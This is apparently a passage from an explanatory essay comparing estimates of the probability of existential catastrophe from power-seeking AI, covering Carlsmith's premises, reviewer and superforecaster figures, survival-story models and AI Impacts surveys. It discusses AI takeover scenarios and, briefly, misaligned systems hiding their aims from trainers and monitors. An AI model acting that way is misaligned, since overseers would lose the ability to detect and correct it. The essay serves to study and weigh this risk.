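0.65 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.249,

or about 25%. If APS systems arrive and the incentives to build them are strong, the first two figures drop out and the probability is about 48%. The preventable risk in this illustration is about 20 percentage points by 2070, since the overall estimate is 5%.

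Even if all three of the raised figures were 100%, the overall probability would be only 49%, because he gives a 48% chance that APS systems don't arrive by 2070 or that nobody has a strong reason to build them. Anyone who thinks catastrophe by 2070 is more likely than not must also dispute his figures for timelines or incentives, however pessimistic they are about alignment. This limit doesn't apply to estimates that assume powerful AI has arrived, as many do.

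The illustration also leaves the incentives figure at 80%, which may be too high for a world where companies can't get their systems to follow instructions.

### What the reviewers thought

Twelve reviewers, including philosophers, forecasters and AI safety researchers, gave their own figures for the same argument. The table shows, as percentages, the figures from the ten who answered most of the questions separately, along with Carlsmith's original figures and those of a group of professional forecasters.

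| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
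| Anonymous | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

The other two reviewers gave the highest and lowest estimates. Nate Soares of MIRI grouped the premises differently and arrived at more than 77%. A second anonymous reviewer gave less than 0.001% but may have misread the final premise.

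Because the estimates are multiplied together, raising one from 1% to 10% multiplies the result by the same factor as raising it from 10% to 100%. By ratio, the reviewers in the table disagree most about alignment difficulty, where the highest estimate is 800 times the lowest, and disempowerment, where it is 190 times the lowest. Thorstad's answers account for most of that spread. Without them, the widest disagreements are about timelines and high-impact failures, where the highest estimate is roughly nine times the lowest.

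The most pessimistic reviewers differ from Carlsmith mainly over how well people will cope. Daniel Kokotajlo disagrees with him most about disempowerment, giving it 95% where Carlsmith gives 40%. He thinks there are many ways suitable warning shots might never come, and he doubts that civilisation would respond well if they did. Soares expects people to be so incompetent that they could fail even if alignment were only moderately hard. He also thinks few systems would be capable enough to do enormous damage but still weak enough for people to stop afterwards.

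Leopold Aschenbrenner expects correction to be relatively easy unless AI improves very suddenly or many systems keep up a coordinated deception for a long time. He thinks rival powers would hold each other in check, people could restrict access to computing hardware, and other AI systems would help. He gives only 50% to the last premise, since an uncorrected system's values might be only subtly wrong, or even better than ours. Ben Garfinkel gives 15% to alignment difficulty because he thinks developers may find it easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power.

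David Wallace and the anonymous reviewer in the table both put the risk at 2%, but for different reasons. Wallace gives APS systems only a 10% chance of arriving by 2070, partly because he suspects that nobody will be able to build one without understanding how to give it the right goals. If one arrived tomorrow, his other figures would imply a risk of about 17%. The anonymous reviewer considers APS systems 90% likely but expects people to prevent the worst failures, so an arrival tomorrow would raise that estimate only from 2.3% to 2.5%.

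### Thorstad's review

David Thorstad's overall estimate is 0.00002%, or about one in five million. He is more confident than Carlsmith that APS systems will arrive, and he agrees that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe. But he doubts that disempowerment would be permanent. He asked for a positive argument for instrumental convergence, and for a clearer account of agentic planning and of how much strategic awareness a system would need.

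His total is so low almost entirely because of two figures, the 0.1% for alignment difficulty and the 0.5% for disempowerment. If he had used Carlsmith's 40% for both, his total would be about 0.7%, not far from Aschenbrenner's or Garfinkel's.

One can reasonably argue for low estimates of both. If nobody has given a good argument that AI systems will seek power, one might assume that they won't, just as Alexander assumes that an untested drug doesn't cure cancer. Almost all of humanity permanently losing power would also be unprecedented, and it requires that nobody ever reverses the loss.

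This supports rejecting the high-risk claim, but it doesn't seem to support a figure as low as 0.1%. There may be an argument for power-seeking that nobody has found yet, and people who have studied the question for years give estimates from 15% to 80%. If Thorstad had even 1% credence in Carlsmith's 5%, his total would be at least 0.05%, more than 2,000 times the figure he gave.

### The superforecasters

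Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, for a further review by "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The superforecasters first answered alone, then challenged one another's views on a shared platform and made their final revisions in May 2023. The table gives the median of their final answers.

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps of the argument. Their probabilities for timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. They were far more optimistic about the last three steps, where their probabilities multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%.

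Their 1% would therefore be a poor guide to a world without safety work. They think that if APS systems arrive and people have strong incentives to build them, dangerous systems are more likely than not to be tempting to deploy, but they expect the damage to stay limited. Some of that optimism may come from doubts about how much an AI system could do. Any optimism that comes from trusting people to respond wouldn't apply if they didn't. Someone who accepted their first three figures, but used 90% and 70% for the next two to represent a world where people don't respond, would get a 26% chance of permanent disempowerment.

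The last premise makes the gap look wider than it is. The superforecasters gave only a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment by AI would be an existential catastrophe, while Carlsmith gave 95%. He regards this as largely an ethical question, where a good forecasting record matters less.

In separate questions, they put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%. If it arrives by then, they see a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. The 40% is half their figure for APS systems. Both figures could be right because the definitions differ, though Carlsmith wondered whether they differ enough to explain the gap.

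In 2023 Carlsmith wrote that these results had changed his view somewhat, but not much, and he gave no new estimate. The written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how far to trust the superforecasters on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. He had already taken into account that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he does. Still, he accepted that the superforecasters' low figures should make him less confident, since high ones would have made him more confident.

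### Does adding steps push the answer down?

Kokotajlo and Soares both worried that the calculation was biased towards low answers. Yudkowsky calls this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give any claim a very high probability, so the more steps an argument has, the lower the product tends to be. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% can't get more than 53% from six steps, or more than 12% from twenty. Choosing six probabilities at random between 10% and 90%, without any knowledge of AI, would give an average product of about 1.6%.

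A related mistake is to ignore what we would learn if the earlier steps happened. Suppose misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. We would then know that alignment was hard, that companies had deployed dangerous systems anyway, and that any warning shots had not been enough to stop them. Those facts should make further failures seem much more likely. A forecaster who bases the probability of disempowerment on how competent governments look today leaves out this evidence, just as the traveller did by using the probability for an ordinary day.

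Carlsmith acknowledges both problems. He also notes that the conclusion could be true even if one of the premises is false, so he treats his product as a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. In reply to a reader, he guessed that scenarios in which the incentives or alignment premise is false make up no more than about half the risk. If so, including them would at most roughly double his estimate.

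The same reader argued that a 5% estimate amounts to 95% confidence that no such catastrophe will happen by 2070, and asked what the world would have to look like for the method to give a high number. With six premises, even a 50% chance of catastrophe requires an average probability of about 89% per premise. Soares and Eli Lifland also object that the method starts with what catastrophe would require instead of what humanity would need to do to survive.

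Carlsmith's defence is that an argument with fewer premises can hide necessary steps. A bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better, and some events do require many things to go wrong. People often overestimate the chance of dramatic events, and experienced forecasters break a question into steps partly to correct for this. For example, a border clash may make war feel likely until someone asks how often clashes escalate and how often escalation leads to war.

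Forecasters can use a direct estimate and a step-by-step product to check each other. A direct estimate of 30% implies an average of about 82% for each of six steps. A forecaster who can't defend figures that high should lower the direct estimate. If they can easily defend them but their own step-by-step product is 5%, they have probably set the individual figures too low.

Some of the reviewers' answers suggest that the bias is real. The probabilities Kokotajlo gave for the premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate is 65%. The superforecasters' median probabilities multiply to 0.2%, but their median overall estimate is 1%. The superforecasters' gap is weaker evidence, because medians for separate questions need not multiply to the median overall estimate, even if every forecaster is consistent.

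### Ranges in place of single figures

A single figure for each premise also hides how unsure people are. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 contest entry by Bates (posted online as Froolow), instead uses distributions, which spread the probability over a range of possible values. Its headline estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is about 1.6%, but it mainly argues that averages mislead when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

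A simple example shows why using distributions changes the typical answer. Suppose each of six steps has a probability of either 20% or 80%, and both are equally likely. Using the average of 50% for every step gives 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. If the steps vary independently, the 64 possible combinations of low and high values also give an average of 1.6%, but 42 of them give about 0.4% or less. A few dangerous combinations, the highest at 26%, pull up the average.

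But the average is the right figure for how likely catastrophe is. By the law of total probability, someone who doesn't know which of the 64 worlds is real should put the probability at 1.6%, not 0.4%. In the discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, one reader asked what could justify using a geometric mean over possible worlds. A geometric mean multiplies n figures and takes the nth root, so it gives much less weight to a few high values than an ordinary average does. The reply was that a geometric mean of odds is a good default for combining forecasts from equally well-informed people, though there are exceptions and the philosopher Toby Ord had raised objections. But combining several people's guesses about one world is a different task from averaging over worlds that might be real.

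The median estimate among the twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report is about 3%, but the arithmetic mean is about 17%, and two reviewers, Soares and Kokotajlo, account for roughly 70% of that mean. Neither number is very authoritative, since the reviewers were not a random sample of any group.

The example also assumed that the steps vary independently. If they all depend on one underlying fact, such as how hard AI systems are to control, the probabilities could all be 20% or all be 80%. If those two cases are equally likely, the average risk is 13%, about eight times higher than with independent steps, even though the range for each step hasn't changed. Carlsmith had tried drawing the probabilities of his own premises from ranges, and he warned that this misses some correlations.

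Another commenter objected that the essay varies the figures but not the structure of the argument, and expected uncertainty about the structure to raise the estimated risk substantially. Bates agreed that the structure was fixed but thought a different one might just as well lower the estimate for the specific catastrophe in question. For example, a model in which researchers may solve alignment either before or after dangerous AI appears gives a risk about a third lower.

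The calculation is more useful for deciding what to study. An average risk of 5% could mean that the risk is about 5% in every plausible world, or that it is 50% in one world out of ten and almost zero in the rest. In the second case, research that showed which kind of world we are in would be very valuable, because it would move the estimate to either 50% or almost zero.

### Counting each outcome once

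A decomposition can also go wrong by counting an outcome twice or leaving it out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) analyses how various failures could lead to permanent catastrophe and which barriers might stop them. It gives no numerical estimate, but it sets out rules for making one.

They distinguish between human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment. These outcomes can overlap, since extinction also ends human influence over the future. Suppose, with invented figures, that the probability of extinction is 4%, that of permanent disempowerment is 6%, and that of both together is 3%. The chance of at least one is then 4 + 6 − 3 = 7%. Adding the first two figures would give 10%. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each outcome, 96% and 94%, would also imply a risk of nearly 10%, because it treats the outcomes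 as independent.

Their next rule is to split the total into branches that can't both happen. Let D be a civilisation-scale disaster caused by AI, and let C be any of the permanent outcomes. Then

P(C) = P(D) × P(C | D) + P(C and no D).

The last term covers futures such as the one Shah described, in which people gradually hand the economy over to AI systems and never get it back. Carlsmith's 5% also leaves out some of these futures, because his fourth premise requires a trillion dollars of damage. The probability of a gradual loss of control without such damage would have to be added.

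Sienicki and Sienicki also object to multiplying capability, autonomy, access to the outside world and similar factors into a single risk score. Such a score is zero if any factor is zero, but an AI system with no autonomy can still help a person do enormous harm. Multiplication that suits one route to harm may therefore be wrong for another. Carlsmith's chain avoids this problem because it multiplies conditional probabilities along one route and isn't meant to cover misuse.

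Safety work complicates the calculation further, because it changes which disasters remain possible. Suppose that without safety work, the chance of a civilisation-scale disaster is 20%, and 25% of such disasters are permanent, so the risk of a permanent disaster is 5%. Suppose safety work then prevents most of the disasters people would have recovered from. The chance of a disaster falls to 8%, but the share that are permanent doubles to 50%, so the risk of a permanent disaster falls to 4%.

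The same thing could happen to Carlsmith's disempowerment figure. Without safety work, more of the trillion-dollar failures might be crude and reversible, so the 70% used in the conversion above may be too high even if the 90% for high-impact failures is about right. Anyone who removes safety work from one premise has to reconsider all the later ones.

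## Estimates that multiply the failures of each way to survive

Carlsmith lists what would have to go wrong for AI to cause a catastrophe. Another approach is to list the ways humanity could survive, estimate how likely each is to fail, and multiply the failures. Three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, do this with four ways to survive:

- AI progress stalls because the science is too hard.
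- People ban research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- Extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their aims give them no reason to destroy humanity.
- Some of these systems would destroy humanity if they could, but people reliably detect and disable them.

They compare this to tossing up to four coins, each of which may be weighted. If the first lands heads, humanity survives. If it lands tails, humanity tosses the next one, and four tails in a row mean destruction. In symbols,

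P(catastrophe) = P(no stall) × P(no ban | no stall) × P(unsafe aims | no stall or ban) × P(oversight fails | the other three have failed).

The table shows their examples, which describe imaginary people. Each figure is the percentage chance that one way to survive works if the ones above it have failed.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Fan of bans | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
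| Progress stalls | 90 | 50 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Ban | 90 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Safe aims | 90 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Oversight | 90 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| **Probability of catastrophe** | **0.01** | **6.25** | **21.6** | **47.9** | **65.6** |

The pessimist thinks each of the four ways to survive is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does. Catastrophe requires all four to fail, so the pessimist's probability of catastrophe is 9⁴, or 6,561, times as high. Someone who gives each way a 5–25% chance of working would get a probability of catastrophe between 32% and 81%.

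Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's figures and conclude that the risk is at least 5%. If there is an 80% chance that a stall or a ban saves humanity, safe aims or oversight must succeed in more than 75% of the remaining cases to keep the total risk below 5%. They think it is hard to be that confident.

A 5% risk is far above zero but doesn't support the high-risk claim if the threshold is 50%. If all four ways to survive are equally reliable, each must fail more than about 84% of the time for catastrophe to be more likely than not. For the risk to be below 1%, each must fail less than about 32% of the time.

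### Surviving for thousands of years

These estimates cover the next few thousand years, which makes every way to survive look less reliable. Cappelen and colleagues accept that today's language models may never lead to AGI and that training data could run out, but they think such obstacles matter more over decades than over millennia. They also argue that AI progress could stop just short of superintelligence and still be too late, because millions of systems with roughly human abilities could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and the world's weapons.

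A ban would require decision-makers to believe that AI is extremely dangerous, to decide that the danger outweighs the benefits, and to coordinate with their rivals. An accident might help bring about a ban. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but people still use the machines that cause air pollution, which kills about seven million people a year. None of the paper's historical examples held back a technology for a thousand years.

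An AI system's aims could be safe without being kind. For example, a system interested only in obscure mathematics might leave people alone. But if a company built a system that promptly flew off into space, the company would build another that it could use. The paper also argues that AI systems would compete with people for scarce resources and resist human control.

Oversight can fail because people make mistakes and shutdown switches can break. If the chance of a disastrous failure were 0.1% each year, the cumulative chance would be about 4% by 2070 but 95% over 3,000 years. AI could help improve oversight, but Cappelen and colleagues expect new AI abilities to sometimes get ahead of safety methods. They also think developers would respond to a perfectly safe system by building a more powerful one.

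The pessimist's 66% therefore doesn't conflict with Carlsmith's 5% by 2070, or with any other estimate for this century. The estimates also cover different outcomes. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, and a future in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude AI systems that govern the world but leave people plenty of personal freedom, which would be a takeover by Christiano's definition, but include destruction by terrorists who misuse AI, which Carlsmith leaves out.

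### The formula without safety work

A stall requires no safety work, because nobody can build the dangerous systems anyway. A ban is a form of regulation, and oversight takes testing, monitoring and a reliable way to shut systems down. If people made no effort of any kind, neither would exist, and the formula would become

P(catastrophe | do(no safety work)) = P(no stall) × P(unsafe aims if nobody tries to make them safe | no stall).

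Safe aims are harder to classify because developers might produce them by luck, or while training a system to be useful, though deliberate work presumably makes them more likely. Cappelen and colleagues don't calculate an estimate for a world without safety work, but the percentages below follow from their figures.

| Probability of catastrophe | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Fan of bans | Pessimist |
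|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the paper | 0.01 | 6.25 | 21.6 | 47.9 | 65.6 |
| No ban or oversight, safe aims as likely as before | 1 | 25 | 45 | 76 | 81 |
| No ban or oversight, no chance of safe aims | 10 | 50 | 90 | 95 | 90 |

The estimate without safety work should fall between the last two rows. For the strong optimist, it is 1–10%, at least a hundred times the overall estimate. Someone can therefore think the risk is negligible solely because they expect people to deal with it.

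The pessimist is more worried than the alignment fan but expects safety work to prevent less risk, 15–24 percentage points compared with 23–68.

These figures are rough, partly because the chance of safe aims in the first table assumes that a ban has failed. People who can't agree on a ban may also be unusually careless about alignment, so the chance of safe aims could be higher in a world that never considered a ban. The figures also depend on what counts as having no safety work. If only the people motivated by long-term risk were missing, governments might still ban AI after a terrible accident, and companies would still monitor their products.

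Some safety work could make a ban less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody sees a need for a ban, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Preventing any one accident may hardly affect the chance of a ban, so they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen. But the example shows that removing a type of safety work from the calculation may require changing the other figures. They suggest judging each strategy by the probability of catastrophe conditional on adopting it.

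### When failures go together

The moderate optimist's 6.25% assumes that each way to survive still has a 50% chance of working after the earlier ones have failed. Suppose instead that a stall fails half the time, and that each of the others fails 80% of the time once the earlier ones have failed. The probability of catastrophe is then

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.256,

or 25.6%, about four times as high.

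Failures could occur together like this for several reasons. Governments that can't agree on a ban may be in a race, and companies in a race may cut back on testing. An AI system that hides its aims from the people who train it may also be able to hide them from the people who monitor it.

The formula allows for all this because it uses conditional probabilities, but a reader who estimates each safeguard's chance of failure separately will get too low a probability of catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues call the challenges to the four ways "structurally independent", although they acknowledge that the challenges to safe aims and to oversight overlap somewhat. Even entirely separate challenges wouldn't make the failures independent, since one careless government could mishandle them all.

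Using 50% throughout is also less neutral than it looks. It implies a 50% chance that a stall saves humanity, 25% that a ban does, 12.5% for safe aims, and 6.25% each for oversight and catastrophe. If these five outcomes were equally likely, the probability of catastrophe would be 20%. Grossi (2025) also argues in *What are the odds?* that, because of how the layers are related, someone with no reason to favour one possibility over another should find catastrophe more likely than it first seems. But ignorance justifies neither 20% nor 6.25%, because both depend on how one divides the future into possible outcomes.

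### Soares's argument that survival needs many successes

Nate Soares thinks it is a mistake to treat survival as the easy outcome. His *Comments on Carlsmith's 'Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?'* (2021) uses Carlsmith's three-premise version of the argument. He gives 85% to powerful AI becoming possible and affordable by 2070, 95% to alignment being much harder than building tempting but dangerous systems, and 95% to those systems then disempowering people on a catastrophic scale. Multiplying these gives about a 77% chance of catastrophe, which he considers a little too low. Most of his hope comes from the 15% chance that people have more time than he expects. If powerful AI arrives by 2070, his figures give a 90% chance of catastrophe.

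In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. "Disjunctive" means that any one of several failures would be enough to cause ruin. To avoid it, the world needs a strategy that stops anyone from destroying it with AI, researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment, and the organisations that build AI have to manage it safely.

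Suppose each of these three has an independent 50% chance of going right. The risk of catastrophe is 87.5% if humanity needs all three to survive, but 12.5% if any one is enough. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that people dispute the structure of catastrophic scenarios as well as the numbers, and usually leave this uncertainty out of any explicit calculation. Someone who thought humanity was equally likely to need all three or just one could average the two risks and get 50%.

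Soares prefers the demanding structure partly because using AI to end the danger would mean stopping every other dangerous system while leaving people with a good future, whereas an AI system that doesn't care about people has many cruder and more destructive options. He also doubts that a warning would lead to a ban, since even after Covid-19 people haven't banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous.

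Carlsmith replied in comments on Soares's review that survival doesn't strictly need every condition. People might survive even if powerful AI arrives within 20 years, and a research community that isn't especially competent might solve alignment if the problem is fairly easy. Survival would also be more likely if the conditions tended to succeed or fail together. If the three 50% conditions always did, humanity would survive half the time instead of one time in eight. Carlsmith doubts that the difficulty of alignment has much to do with how soon AI arrives or how well civilisation responds, although evidence that Yudkowsky is right about one of these might make it more likely that he is right about the others.

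They also disagreed about evolution, which Yudkowsky and Soares use as evidence that training can produce unintended aims. Carlsmith thinks it is weak evidence about how hard alignment would be for people intelligently trying to achieve it, because natural selection involved no such effort. If he is right, the comparison with evolution supports a high estimate of the risk without safety work better than a high estimate of the overall risk.

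The two structures can be combined. In *AI Survival Stories* the four ways to survive are alternatives, but a ban has three requirements of its own. Suppose a stall has a 50% chance, while a ban, safe aims and oversight each have three independent requirements with a 50% chance of being met. Each of those three ways then works only 12.5% of the time, and the probability of catastrophe is

0.5 × 0.875³ = 0.335,

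or about 33%, compared with the moderate optimist's 6.25%. Soares makes a similar point when he says that the difficult task is to reconcile a list of what catastrophe requires with a list of what survival requires.

### Lifland's lasting safety

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed Carlsmith's report, thinks people should ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He compares this to a board game, where a good player aims for a position that will probably win rather than just trying not to lose on the next turn. Humanity might be in such a position if the major developers had agreed to slow down, less dangerous AI systems were helping to catch dangerous ones, and researchers had time to work on alignment.

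He worries that Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to picture one dangerous system, or one group of them, and ask whether people could stop it. But even if they did, other developers could build more dangerous systems. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. Lifland's own figures for the six premises give a 30% risk, which he raises to 35–40% to include AI catastrophes that don't fit the premises.

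Carlsmith agreed that humanity needs to reach a state where nobody deploys AI systems that disempower humanity, and that his report could have emphasised this more. But he thought a full account of winning would be too broad, because it would include people misusing aligned AI, disappointing futures without any obvious catastrophe, and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that dangers unrelated to AI were outside the report's scope, but still thought it important to ask which states would be stable.

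His argument matters more over long periods. Humanity could reach 2070 safely through delays and luck but still have no lasting protection. A forecaster who expects this should give a low probability of catastrophe by 2070 and a much higher one over a thousand years.

### Missing ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues say that their method puts the burden of proof on sceptics. Dung (2025) replies in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* that neither side should treat its own view as the default.

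He also argues that the method tends to overestimate the risk, because anyone who lists ways to survive will probably miss some. For example, there might be many superhuman AI systems with unsafe aims, none strong enough to defeat the rest. People could then survive without overseeing any of them, much as people survive today because no single person can kill everyone else. Adding an "other" category doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the chance of something they haven't thought of.

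In their responses to critics, Cappelen and colleagues agree to add competing AI systems as a fifth way to survive. If it had a 30% chance of working after the other four had failed, the moderate optimist's risk would fall from 6.25% to 4.4%. But they point out that the systems might fight each other, or the dangerous ones might easily destroy humanity even with safe ones around.

They doubt that other omissions make much difference. A list of the obvious reasons a friend might skip your party, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, will probably include the real one, because people have skipped so many parties before. But nobody has lived alongside superintelligence, so a list of ways to survive it is much more likely to be incomplete. Even Soares places most of his hope in a surprise he hasn't thought of.

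In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc objects to how Cappelen and colleagues treat safe aims. He argues that countries have conflicting goals and want power, but that this alone doesn't show they will destroy humanity. In his view, Cappelen and colleagues seem to assume that destruction is the default, and need to show that AI systems would want power badly enough to destroy people for it. Cappelen and colleagues answer that countries deter one another because they are comparably strong, while people and superintelligent AI wouldn't be. They add that over thousands of years countries might cause extinction too. The point about deterrence explains why an AI system might get away with destroying humanity, but not why it would want to. If Svarc's objection raised the moderate optimist's chance of safe aims from 50% to 90%, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 1.25%.

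Dung recommends using both methods. A list of ways to survive gives an upper bound on the risk, because it leaves some out, while an argument like Carlsmith's gives a lower bound, because it leaves out some routes to catastrophe. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong. Carlsmith's 5% by 2070 and the strong optimist's 0.01% over thousands of years conflict in this way, even allowing for small differences in what they count as a catastrophe.

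The bounds are only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate them. Multiplying the probabilities of failure can also make the estimated risk of catastrophe too low, as multiplying Carlsmith's six premises can. Someone who never assigns a failure a probability above 90% can't get above the pessimist's 66%, and a fifth way to survive would lower that limit to 59%. Soares's structure has the opposite bias, since people who hesitate to call any requirement more than 90% likely will underestimate the chance that all of them are met.

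## Estimates from surveys and forecasting tournaments

Most people who put a probability on catastrophe estimate it directly instead of multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. Survey organisers ask them for the final number, and each respondent decides privately how much weight to give to alignment, politics and everything else. This avoids the biases that come from splitting an estimate into steps, but it hides respondents' reasoning, including their assumptions about safety work.

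### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, Katja Grace's organisation, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. About 10% replied. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents.

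The main question was how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Some respondents got one of two slightly different versions. Across all three versions, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The other 74% gave less than 25%, so they reject the high-risk claim if the threshold is 50%, but about half of all respondents think the risk is far from negligible.

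These are presumably overall estimates, since the question doesn't mention safety work. In the same survey, 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety, which suggests that many think it would help. But nobody asked them how much higher their estimates would be without safety work.

The survey question covers deliberate misuse as well as misaligned AI. Grace acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that it isn't clear how much of their probability respondents assign to literal extinction, and she has some evidence that the share is low. News coverage has often ignored this. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines about the 2023 survey as variations on the claim that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

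The median for the main question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but a small shift in opinion can cause a jump like this because people tend to answer in round numbers. Across the three versions, about 47% of respondents gave at least 10% in 2023, compared with 51% in 2024. The mean for the main question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they came out. AI has improved a great deal since December 2024, so the same people might answer differently today.

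A respondent can give catastrophe a substantial probability, such as 10%, and still worry more about something else. In the 2024 survey, 83% thought AI's power to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while fewer than half thought the same about powerful AI with the wrong goals. In another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they answered in their own words.

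### How wording changes the answers

AI Impacts assigned the versions of its question at random, so any large difference between the groups should come from the wording. These are the 2023 results. Everyone also answered the question in the last row.

| Question, 2023 | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
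| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Advanced AI has an "extremely bad" long-run impact, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The median was twice as high among people asked specifically about loss of control. Yet any catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI, so the outcome in the second row can't be more likely than the one in the first. No individual contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version. Perhaps people give a higher number when the question describes how the disaster would happen, because they can imagine it more easily. The effect is smaller than it looks from the medians, since the share who gave at least 10% differs by only four percentage points.

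For the last question, respondents assumed that machines would eventually be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, well below the 16.2% for the first question. This is odd, because assuming that such powerful AI arrives ought to raise the risk. One explanation is that people give the worst outcome a lower probability when they also have to assign probabilities to all the others.

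Wording has an even larger effect on forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. In 2024, the researchers' forecasts implied a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead, the date was 2098. The 56-year gap is hard to explain, since an occupation is made up of tasks. This uncertainty also affects any estimate of catastrophe by a certain date.

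The answer to a survey question can be misreported even when the question is worded correctly. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, runs a panel of AI experts called LEAP. It asked members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" path, and the average answer was 23%. As a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* noted, the institute at first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after criticism. The two differ because a panelist could be certain that progress will be slow and still expect 23% of the others to call it rapid.

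### Telling a tiny risk from a small one

Percentages are a poor way to ask about very small probabilities. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million but feels obliged to answer in whole numbers must choose between 0%, which breaks Cromwell's rule, and 1%, which is 10,000 times too high.

AI Impacts describes an experiment in which Karger and colleagues (2023) gave members of the public examples of rare events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than those given as percentages. Dividing 5% by a million gives one in 20 million.

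Grace gives several reasons to doubt that AI researchers who answer 5% mean something so small. If they wanted to express a tiny probability in whole numbers, they would probably write 0% or 1%. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if they also meant "almost never". People who have thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI give answers similar to or slightly higher than those of people who haven't, although they have had more time to notice the mistake. As far as she knows, only this one experiment has found the effect.

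The "1 in X" method can also bias answers. People who have just read about lightning may give a tiny number because the example probabilities were tiny, just as people asked for a percentage may give 5% because it feels small. The experiment doesn't establish which answer is closer to what people believe, and many of them may not have had a definite belief before they were asked.

So a survey is poor evidence about whether the risk is 1% or one in a million, but better evidence about how many people think the risk is large. Suppose everyone who answered 5% or less to the main question in 2023 really meant zero. At most 53% of respondents could be in this group, so the mean would fall from 16.2% to no lower than about 13.5%. The mean comes mostly from high answers, such as 50%, which rounding can't explain.

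### Who takes part

When only 10% or 15% of people reply to a survey about AI's future, those who do may not represent the field. Worried researchers might be more likely to answer, which would make the field look more worried than it is.

AI Impacts tried to prevent selection bias in its 2023 survey. Its invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, and it paid respondents $50. Around 95% of those who answered any question reached the last page, so few could have quit over the questions about extinction. Only about 10% said they had a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and respondents who had given those impacts little or very little thought also had a median of 5%.

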